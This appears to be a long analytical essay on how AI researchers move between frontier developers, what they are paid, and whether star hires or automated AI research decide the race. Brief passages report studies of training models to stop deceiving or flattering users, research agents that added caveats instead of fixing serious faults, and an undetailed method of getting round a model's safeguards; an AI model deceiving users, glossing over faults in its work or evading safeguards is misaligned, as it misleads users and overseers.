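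Netscape's defeat is also a partial precedent. Google can put Gemini into Android, Chrome and search and pay for it with advertising, while OpenAI has to earn or raise the money to serve its free users. However, giving away AI is much more expensive than giving away a browser, because every answer from Gemini uses chips that Google could have rented to someone else. The more capable the model and the longer it works on each task, the more a free version costs. Google can afford to undercut a chatbot that answers short questions, but it would be far more expensive to give away a programming assistant that works for hours at a time, the kind of product that has increased Anthropic's revenue.

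## Where do top researchers go, and what do firms pay them?

The large technology firms can outbid independent developers for staff, yet Google has been losing some of its best-known researchers to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Moves between companies

The largest study of such moves covers the years before ChatGPT. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to track moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. It counted a move as an AI move if the old job's title or description contained an AI-related term. In 2022, 73 percent of AI moves were to the 10 percent of firms that hired the most, up from 56 percent in 2010.

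Firms that had already hired many AI workers found it easier to attract more. In the United States, a firm that had hired ten times as many AI workers as another could expect to hire about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about nine times as many for other workers.

But the leading firms changed often. Li and colleagues ranked firms by how central they were in the network of workers' moves between firms. In an average year, 27 percent of the US firms in the top tenth for AI workers dropped out of it, compared with under 10 percent for other workers. Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central US firms in 2022, so these data cover far more people than the few who build frontier models.

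The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) measured retention at AI developers using public LinkedIn profiles. Two years after joining, 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there, compared with 67 percent of OpenAI's. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11 percent of these recruits a year and OpenAI about 18 percent. The figures include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

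SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Some of this difference may reflect the companies' sizes. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic and all of them were equally likely to switch, five would move from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way. SignalFire doesn't mention adjusting for this in its note on methods.

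*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten firms, excluding managers and executives. The table combines Zeki's figures with SignalFire's retention rates.

| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Recruits still there after two years |
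|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

The number of hires per departure depends heavily on growth. A company that loses 10 percent of its staff in a year hires two people for each one who leaves if it grows by 10 percent, and 16 if it grows by 152 percent. Anthropic's ratio of 22 therefore mostly reflects its fast growth, although its retention is good too.

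DeepMind has declined, however. In the second quarter of 2023, it hired about 12 people for each one who left. Its share of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta, another large technology firm, and 14 percent to OpenAI.

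Zeki also found a "net loss" in language models and related systems, because 19.2 percent of leavers specialised in them but only 15.6 percent of joiners did. DeepMind could still have gained specialists overall. If it hired 200 people and lost 100, about 31 specialists joined and 19 left. It may well have lost experience, though, since a new recruit rarely knows as much about Gemini as someone who helped build it.

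### The best-known moves

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, announced on 19 May 2026 that he was joining Anthropic's pre-training team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. On 18 June Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and joint head of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI. The next day John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, announced that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic.

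When a prominent researcher changes firms, colleagues often follow. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon joined him at Anthropic. According to Zeki, 13 of the 29 named authors of the AlphaFold2 paper have now left DeepMind, though not all for the same place.

Others have started their own companies. Nolan reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had already left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

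Such start-ups struggle to keep their own founders. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took about 20 of its employees with her to Thinking Machines Lab, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* The lab raised $2 billion before it had a product. By August 2026, four of its co-founders had left within a year, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went back to OpenAI, and Zoph left again five months later.

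Anthropic loses people as well. In November Catherine Wu, who led product work on Claude Code, moved to OpenAI. She had also left in July 2025 for the company behind Cursor, but returned about two weeks later.

Some researchers have left American companies for China. Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist that December. The big Chinese technology companies now compete to some extent with American companies for the same talent. Fortune (2026) wrote in January that Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot did not, and it may be right about them.

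*Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that the most technically significant people don't stay at any one organisation for long. This seems too strong. Dean stayed at Google for 27 years, and Anthropic says all seven of its co-founders still control the company together.

### How much do they earn?

The highest reported pay figures are the least certain. In July 2025, WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years. Meta disputed this and said that people were misrepresenting the size and structure of its offers. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years from Meta after turning down half as much.

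Such a sum can include shares that the researcher receives only after several years, or only if the company meets certain targets, so two people could correctly describe the same offer as $300 million and as $50 million. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) also puts the largest packages in the hundreds of millions, but it refers to the 2025 reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

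OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or roughly $6 billion across about 4,000 employees, according to The Wall Street Journal, which cited financial data that OpenAI gave to investors. But a few very large awards could raise the average well above what a typical employee received. If 100 people received $20 million each, the other 3,900 would average about $1 million.

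Visa filings are the best evidence for base salaries. An American company that wants to employ a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa must report the salary to the Department of Labor, which publishes it. In filings from early 2025, Business Insider found average salaries of about $292,000 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI and $387,500 for 14 at Anthropic. The samples are small and exclude everyone who doesn't need a visa, and the figures leave out shares and bonuses.

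Salaries have probably risen since then. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that Anthropic advertises $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers. But employees get more in shares than in salary. OpenAI's average stock pay was about five times the average salary in its visa filings.

A large firm can easily afford even the disputed offers. An offer of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year, so 100 of them would cost $7.5 billion a year, less than 6 percent of Meta's forecast capital spending for 2026. Keeping the researchers is harder, and Axios reported that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

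### Hiring a start-up without buying it

Large firms also hire whole teams at once. They pay a start-up for a licence to its technology and offer jobs to the founders and the staff they want. The start-up uses the payment to compensate its investors and continues with the remaining staff.

Hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its technology is usually faster than buying the company. American law requires firms to notify regulators before a large acquisition and wait for clearance, but these deals usually don't trigger that duty. The firm also avoids taking over the start-up's debts and lawsuits. Regulators can still object. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the start-up Inflection's staff counted as a merger, although it let the deal stand.

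Shazeer left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release a chatbot he had built with Daniel De Freitas. The two founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2024 Google paid to license Character.AI's technology and hired Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 others. The Chinese outlet TMTPost puts the price at about $2.7 billion, while Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports more than $2 billion.

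Shazeer stayed for 22 months. If the whole $2.7 billion had gone towards his time, he would have cost Google more than $120 million a month. That overstates the cost of his time, since the money also bought the licence and the other staff, and Google keeps whatever he contributed to Gemini. But Google couldn't stop him from taking his experience to OpenAI.

An ordinary acquisition might have protected Google better. California normally voids promises not to work for a competitor, but it makes an exception for people who sell their business. A licence isn't a sale of the business, so a firm that uses one to avoid merger review may also give up its best chance of keeping the founders from competing with it.

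Start-ups that refuse to sell can still lose people. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, and then hired another co-founder, Daniel Gross. Verdict describes a similar rumour about Andrew Tulloch, who left Thinking Machines for Meta.

### Shares, chips and principles

Shares discourage employees from leaving because they usually vest, or become the employee's property, in stages. A researcher who is granted $8 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years, and leaves after 18 months keeps $3 million and loses $5 million. If the share price has risen tenfold by then, she loses $50 million, and a rival would have to offer at least that much to compensate her.

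Rapid growth makes it expensive to poach staff from a successful developer and helps that developer recruit. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, almost sixteenfold. Each share gained less because the company issued new ones, but Alphabet, already worth trillions of dollars, could not have offered recruits a similar gain. Axios reports that the prospect of a stock market listing gave Anthropic and OpenAI an advantage in recruiting over companies that were already listed.

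Anthropic has now used up much of this advantage. Another sixteenfold rise from its offering price would make it worth more than $17 trillion. OpenAI can still offer shares before a listing. A new start-up can offer shares with far more room to grow, but they are much more likely to end up worthless.

Going public also lets employees sell their shares. The Anthropic prospectus warns that employees may become so rich that they no longer need their jobs. At a 4 percent return, someone with $20 million could earn $800,000 a year, about as much as the highest salary in Anthropic's advertisements for senior engineers. Limits on selling will spread the effect over time. Anthropic had already let staff with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares in 2025, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires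 this month*.

Besides pay, researchers ask how many chips they will get for their experiments. When Meta set up its new AI laboratory in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised more compute per researcher than anywhere else. If a company with 100,000 research chips grows from 500 researchers to 1,000 without buying more chips, each researcher's share falls from 200 chips to 100. The large firms can usually add chips faster, but this gives them an advantage only if they don't need the chips for customers.

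Google has plenty of chips, so researchers must be leaving for other reasons. Current and former employees told Nolan about rivals' pay, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and low morale. DeepMind used to attract people who wanted to do open-ended science, and many of them now have to work on Gemini. DeepMind also began delaying some AI papers by six months. Zeki's founder says the decline in hiring coincided with the stricter publication rules, but this is weak evidence that the rules caused it. Of the people who left DeepMind, 39 percent went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep their most valuable methods secret.

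Concern about safety leads some researchers to join a company and others to leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly over such concerns, and *Pathways to AGI* finds that safety-minded staff tend to leave for Anthropic or for new ventures. But Anthropic staff resign over safety too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for ads in ChatGPT.

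Amodei is reportedly worried that people now join Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. Its interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to The Free Press Journal. The question probably doesn't filter out many people, since any well-prepared candidate can guess the right answer.

### Why it is easier to leave in California

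In most places an employer can ask staff to sign a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce these clauses against employees since 1872, so a researcher in San Francisco can leave OpenAI and join Anthropic within days.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in California than in computer clusters in other states. In other industries, Californians moved no more often than anyone else. California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements therefore seems to increase job changes, but only where people already have strong reasons to move.

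British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based DeepMind held some staff to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. Nando de Freitas, who had left DeepMind for Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees kept asking him how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

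The leading frontier model changes every two to three months, so a researcher who has to wait a year before starting a new job will miss four to six changes. She will still have her judgement and experience, but many of the details she remembers will be out of date. The wait therefore protects DeepMind's secrets quite well in London, but DeepMind has to pay people to do nothing, and the policy may put off others who would like to join.

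Californian employers can still sue over trade secrets. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates, Axios reports. A departing engineer may not take files or secret designs, but it is much harder to stop her from remembering which experiments failed, and that knowledge alone could save her new employer months of work.

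### What employees do with their bargaining power

OpenAI's staff showed their power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. The board reinstated him within five days. If it had refused, Microsoft could have hired most of OpenAI's staff without buying the company.

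Employees now also use this power to influence policy. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a letter calling on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. OpenAI researchers openly criticised a political group that supports the AI industry, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give it another $25 million. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including an auditing bill in California.

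It is hard to know how much of this the employees achieved. OpenAI attributes its positions to the progress of its own technology. Executives also had to respond to a political backlash and a series of safety incidents, and may have decided to shape the rules rather than oppose them all. The July letter has not made Anthropic slow down unilaterally. thezvi reads the prospectus as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but making any slowdown depend on an industry-wide agreement.

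On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, publicly criticized Anthropic's safety practices when he resigned in September, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

Anthropic has given its employees some formal power too. They receive special shares that carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits, and the number each employee gets depends almost entirely on how much of their ordinary stock they pledge to charity. thezvi explains that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that chooses most of the directors. The employees can't do this without the founders, so their threat to leave probably still gives them more power than their votes do.

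That threat works only while researchers are hard to replace. Some told Axios they expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work of building new models. If they are right, they have good reason to ask for money and influence now.

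## Does hiring the best researchers win the race?

Researchers have bargaining power because their employers believe a few of them make a large difference to the next model. If the employers are right, the company that hires the best people should pull ahead.

### Why a few people might matter so much

Large training runs go wrong in ways that textbooks don't cover. Thousands of chips run for weeks, and the model's error rate can suddenly jump. Engineers then have to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved version or change the settings, while the chips cost money every hour. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of one such run, for a model called OPT-175B, which its engineers had restarted by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Someone who has worked on several runs like this recognises problems that a newcomer hasn't seen before.

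Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people pick up mainly by working alongside someone who already has it. Zucker and Darby (1998) argue in *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* that star scientists matter so much because knowledge of new breakthroughs is tacit at first.

Top researchers may also be better at choosing experiments, which matters because AI developers have more ideas than chips to test them on. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this skill in *TasteVal*. They gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models a set of eight AI research problems, with 40 hours on a single chip for each attempt. The person or model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. By their definition, someone who reaches the same score with half the compute has twice the "experimental taste".

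The best human attempts matched the score of OpenAI's o1 model with only about 7 percent of the compute. Choosing experiments well therefore helped about as much as running the chip 14 times as long. But o1 mostly tried small variations on its first solution, and the difference between two professional researchers is surely much smaller than the difference between those people and o1.

Even a small difference in researchers' judgement can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on experiments, and one researcher's choices make those experiments 1 percent more productive. That researcher's judgement is worth about $100 million a year, because the developer would otherwise have to spend that much more to get the same results. The budget is realistic, since Anthropic was already spending at about that rate on training, research and internal use in the first half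 of 2026.

The example assumes that the researcher influences the whole budget. If she influences a tenth of it, her judgement is worth $10 million. The example also assumes that the experiments are worth what they cost, and that the person who would otherwise have had her job would have made different choices. An employer can't check the 1 percent figure, because it can't rerun the year with someone else in charge. It has to rely on her reputation, which may reflect a good team or good luck.

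The effect on the race is much less impressive. If all progress came from experiments, making them 1 percent more productive for a year would give the developer an extra 1 percent of a year's progress:

| Experiments become more productive by | Value a year | Progress gained in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | 4 days |
| 5% | $500 million | 18 days |
| 10% | $1 billion | 5 weeks |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | 3 months |

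A company usually keeps first place for two to three months. To gain that much time over a year, a company's researchers would have to make that year's experiments 17 to 25 percent more productive. A researcher could easily be worth $100 million a year to a company without enabling it to overtake any rival.

A major discovery can matter far more than these percentages suggest, because it opens up an approach nobody was testing. But the discoverer's employer doesn't always benefit most. Google's researchers invented the transformer and published it, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

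### What happens when a star disappears

A star researcher's contribution is hard to measure because good researchers tend to choose good colleagues, who might have done just as well without the star. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) addressed this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They tracked 5,267 of the stars' coauthors, about 47 each, and compared them with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthor had not died.

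The coauthors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. If 47 people each lose that much, their combined loss equals the whole output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. The coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost the most. Those whose star was well connected to the agency that awards research grants lost no more than the others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas rather than access to money.

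An AI developer that loses a star could suffer in a similar way, and the star's knowledge would go to a competitor instead of vanishing. But only about 12 percent of the coauthors worked at the same place as the star, and physical closeness made little difference. University scientists share their ideas with colleagues elsewhere, so employing the star didn't give a university exclusive use of the star's ideas. AI developers are more secretive, so they can probably keep more of the benefit.

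Stars can also hold others back. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes an early version of a follow-up study, which found that scientists who had never worked with the star published 8 percent more in the star's field after the star died. Their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many of these scientists were new to the field. Outsiders seem reluctant to compete with a living star. A company that puts a famous researcher in charge may therefore miss good ideas from people who disagree with him.

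### How long does rare knowledge stay rare?

Biotechnology is a closer parallel to AI because its scientists turned a new technique into companies. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer discovered the basic technique for combining DNA from different organisms. For years, people mostly learned it by working in a laboratory that already used it. In *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, Zucker, Darby and Brewer (1994) examined where and when companies appeared across 183 American regions between 1976 and 1989, and counted the star scientists active in each region. According to NBER's *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*, a star was a scientist with more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries by 1990, or at least 20 articles reporting such discoveries.

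Biotechnology companies tended to start where star scientists were active, even after Zucker and colleagues accounted for the quality of local universities. Once they accounted for the scientists, they found that regions with more venture capital firms had, if anything, fewer new biotechnology companies.

The stars became less important as other people learned the technique. By 1986–1989 it was routine, and the stars had almost no measurable effect on the founding of companies. *Star scientists and institutional transformation* (Zucker and Darby, 1996) estimates that their knowledge was extraordinarily valuable for about 10 to 15 years. *Virtuous Circles of Productivity* explains that the stars helped prolong this period by protecting their ideas and working mostly with people at their own institutions.

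Rare knowledge about AI probably loses its value much faster, because rivals usually match the leading model within months and a researcher in California can change employers within days. The study also explains where companies started, not which succeeded. It supports the idea that a few researchers can start a serious competitor, but provides little evidence on whether hiring more of them keeps a leading company ahead.

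### Do large firms waste the people they hire?

An inventor may achieve less at a large firm than at a young one. Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, linked American patents to the job histories of more than 760,000 inventors. They paired inventors who joined an incumbent (a firm at least 21 years old with at least 1,000 employees) with inventors who joined a firm less than six years old. The inventors in each pair had similar earnings or similar patenting records over the previous four years.

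After the move, the inventors at incumbents earned 12.6 percent more. But they applied for about 6 percent fewer patents, and their patents received about 12 percent fewer citations. Their patents also cited the firm's own earlier patents more often, which suggests they were making smaller improvements to existing products. Akcigit and Goldschlag don't claim that the incumbents caused these differences. Inventors who want a quieter life might prefer large firms.

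An incumbent might have a reason to pay someone more to invent less. Suppose a firm earns $100 from its old product and would earn $120 from a replacement that costs $30 to develop. The firm won't develop the replacement because it would gain only $20 in earnings, which is Arrow's argument about why successful companies are slow to launch new products. A start-up with no old product would develop it and make $90. The firm can therefore offer the start-up's inventor more than $90 to leave, because that protects its $100.

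By the study's definitions, all five large technology firms are incumbents and Anthropic is still a young firm. However, patents are a poor measure of progress in AI, since developers keep many of their best methods secret. The large firms also have little reason to shelve their recruits' ideas for better models while they are competing to build the best ones. They are more likely to shelve an AI agent that would replace profitable office software.

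A firm can still benefit from keeping researchers from its competitors. In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) argue that this works because the supply of researchers doesn't grow much when pay rises. The argument fits AI well, since higher salaries can't quickly produce more people who have trained a frontier model.

### Meta's expensive experiment

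Meta's hiring in 2025 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether a rich company can return to the frontier by spending money on talent. In April it released Llama 4, which disappointed many users. Meta had plenty of chips, so compute alone had not been enough. In June it agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, took charge of a new Meta laboratory, which hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

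The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Within a year, Meta had gone from a failed release to a model about two months behind the frontier.

Meta had also bought many more chips. Its capital spending nearly doubled in 2025, so Muse Spark might have been much better than Llama 4 even without the new staff. But Meta also reported a gain from better methods, which extra chips don't explain. Based on tests on a series of smaller models, it said its new training recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

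The new recruits may not deserve all the credit for Meta's improvement between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. Algorithms improve across the whole industry, and estimates put the yearly gain at between threefold and tenfold. Meta only kept pace with the industry if the tenfold estimate is right, but improved more than three times as much if the threefold estimate is. Its old team could also have learned from the methods DeepSeek had published, and companies often do better after a bad release anyway.

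Amazon is a rough comparison for Meta. It spends even more, though partly on warehouses, and did not hire star researchers on the same scale in 2025. Its open-weight model Ergo was about six months behind the frontier in December 2026. Amazon may have a better model, but the comparison is consistent with the view that Meta's recruits helped it use its chips better.

Muse Spark 1.3, which followed in September 2026, can't settle the question because the team and its hardware had both changed again. Meta expected its capital spending to nearly double again in 2026.

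Meta's experience suggests that a company with enough money and chips can move from well behind to near the front by hiring. Even with both, Meta did not reach first place with Muse Spark.

### Anthropic and DeepSeek

Anthropic is the best example of a competitor founded by a leading developer's former employees. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. They and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. By then, OpenAI and others had published many of the basic ideas behind large language models, but few people outside OpenAI had trained one as large as GPT-3.

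Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 the following year. The founders' experience must have helped, but Anthropic also needed billions of dollars from investors, and much of its compute came from Google and Amazon. Without that backing, the founders could not have afforded to build a frontier model, even though they knew how.

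Losing these people didn't visibly stop OpenAI either. It went on to build ChatGPT and GPT-4. The main harm to OpenAI came later, when it faced a competitor that might not otherwise have existed. A company that judges a departure by the quality of its own next model could miss this harm.

DeepSeek came close to the frontier without hiring many famous people from American laboratories. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of the roughly 200 researchers named on its papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, preferred to hire promising young people and train them himself.

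DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million, at an assumed rental price for its chips. This figure understates what a small team needs, because it leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek also had thousands of chips that its parent company, a hedge fund, had already bought. Its researchers were probably exceptional, though few outsiders had heard of them, so its success is better evidence against paying for researchers' fame than against paying for their ability.

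DeepSeek's R1 model also followed an approach that OpenAI had demonstrated with o1 a few months earlier. A talented new team can evidently learn to build such models quickly, even without experienced researchers, once it knows what to aim for. That makes it harder for a leader to keep its advantage by employing all the researchers who have that experience.

DeepSeek's knowledge has also spread to other companies through staff who left. Luo Fuli, who worked on its V2 model, later joined the phone maker Xiaomi to work on its MiMo models.

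### Have the departures hurt Google?

Google lost Noam Shazeer and John Jumper in June 2026 and Jeff Dean in August. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, 104 days after Shazeer's departure became public. Shazeer had co-led Gemini, so he probably helped make many of the main decisions about Argon before he left. If Argon is weaker than Claude Opus 5.5, as one commentator suspects, the departures are unlikely to be the main reason.

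Jumper's departure is an even worse test, since he is best known for predicting protein structures. Losing him could badly damage Google's work in biology without affecting how well Gemini writes programs.

The effect may take time to appear. In the study by Azoulay and colleagues, the fall in coauthors' output became statistically significant only three to four years after the star's death, perhaps because the coauthors were still using the star's last ideas. AI research moves faster, but the models Google develops from scratch in 2027 will still be a better test than Argon.

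Even if those models disappoint, the departures may be a result of Google falling behind rather than the cause. Some of its staff were already frustrated with its position in the AI race. A company that falls behind for other reasons will lose researchers, and their departure will then look like the cause.

### Does hiring widen the gap or narrow it?

Star researchers have good reasons to gather at the leading company. Their judgement is worth more where they can direct more compute. A researcher who makes experiments 1 percent more productive is worth $100 million to a developer with a $10 billion budget, but only $10 million to one with a $1 billion budget. The developer with the larger budget can pay her more and let her test more of her ideas. If its shares are also rising quickly, rivals will struggle to match its offer. Better researchers then help the company raise more money, which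 buys more chips and attracts more researchers.

But a researcher who leaves also takes knowledge with her. Suppose she moves from the leader to a follower that is four months behind. She remembers which experiments failed, which saves the follower a month of work. The lead shrinks to three months, even though the leader has lost no knowledge.

If she moves from the follower to the leader, her new colleagues already know most of what she remembers. Her judgement might gain the leader four days over the next year. Hiring therefore helps a follower catch up more than it helps a leader extend its lead, which fits what happened at Meta. The example is a little too simple, because a follower can be ahead in some things. Google, for example, knows a great deal about running large models on its own chips, which Anthropic also uses.

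To reach grade 3, a developer would have to keep this knowledge inside the company. Suppose that 100 people understand its most important method, and each has a 10 percent chance of leaving within a year, which is close to Anthropic's rate. The chance that nobody leaves in the next four months is only about 3 percent. If ten people understand the method, the chance is about 70 percent.

A developer can't rely on keeping a method secret for long if hundreds of its people need to use it, even though not everyone who leaves joins a rival and trade-secret law discourages people from revealing everything they know.

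### When AI does the research

AI could make human researchers less valuable by doing their work more cheaply. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with human researchers at training a model to stop an unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving or flattering its users. Teams of five agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on each other's results. The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop each idea.

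Humans proposed ideas for seven kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the agents beat the best human idea for each one after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost roughly $130 over that time, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips they used for training. A researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200, at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

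The researchers were at a serious disadvantage because they could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at frontier laboratories might do better. The agents could also check their progress against benchmarks after each attempt.

In the test by Jaffe and Sherburn, human experts could learn from their results, but the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat them. It had 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. But these problems also came with a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, its taste fell by about half, although they tried this on only four problems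 and the drop could be due to chance.

Their test also left little room for the sort of discovery that makes a researcher famous. It gave everyone a problem to solve, so it didn't measure who could find one worth solving. Neither the models' nor the humans' final submissions contained a truly new component, according to an AI model that compared them with published work.

Agents did much worse without a clear target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents read the literature, fixed broken computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

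The agents began with sensible ideas similar to the authors' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, unconvincing tests. They spent less than half of their budget for model use. AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers but listed them alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The agents lacked the judgement to tell which problems were serious and when to give up on an approach.

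This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the text. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Both models are older than Opus 5.5, so newer models may already do better.

Together, these experiments suggest that AI will first reduce the value of researchers who improve a known score. That includes much of a developer's daily work, such as making training cheaper or raising a model's success rate in programming. People who decide what to measure, or notice that a whole project is heading the wrong way, could become more valuable. If automation lets the same $10 billion of experiments produce four times as much, a human decision that improves the results by 1 percent is worth $400 million instead of $100 million.

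People could also be valuable for catching mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that safety research includes important tasks whose results are hard to check, so AI agents and their human supervisors may both miss the same systematic errors. A thousand automated researchers could then produce a lot of convincing but wrong work, and someone who spotted the error early would save far more than one person's labour.

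The extra value would disappear once models could make these decisions as well as the best people. If such a model were for sale, any developer could pay to use it instead of recruiting top researchers, as Meta had to. Talent would then matter less than how many chips a developer had, which would favour the large technology firms. If the leading developer kept the model to itself, its rivals would still have to rely on people, and hiring the best ones might not be enough to keep up.

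Automation could also make secrets easier to keep. A developer that needs ten people to direct its research instead of several hundred has far fewer people who could leave. It can pay each of the ten enormous sums to stay, and an AI model can't resign and join a competitor. But each of those ten people would know much more about the company's most important work, so a rival would gain more from hiring even one of them.

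## Who could stop a developer that was pulling ahead?

Even a developer that had stopped losing researchers to rivals would need companies to supply its compute and governments to let it operate. It might also choose to slow down.

### Orders that work within days

A US government order has already taken a leading model off the market in a single day. Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index in June 2026. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer.

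The order came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. It was the first known use of those controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

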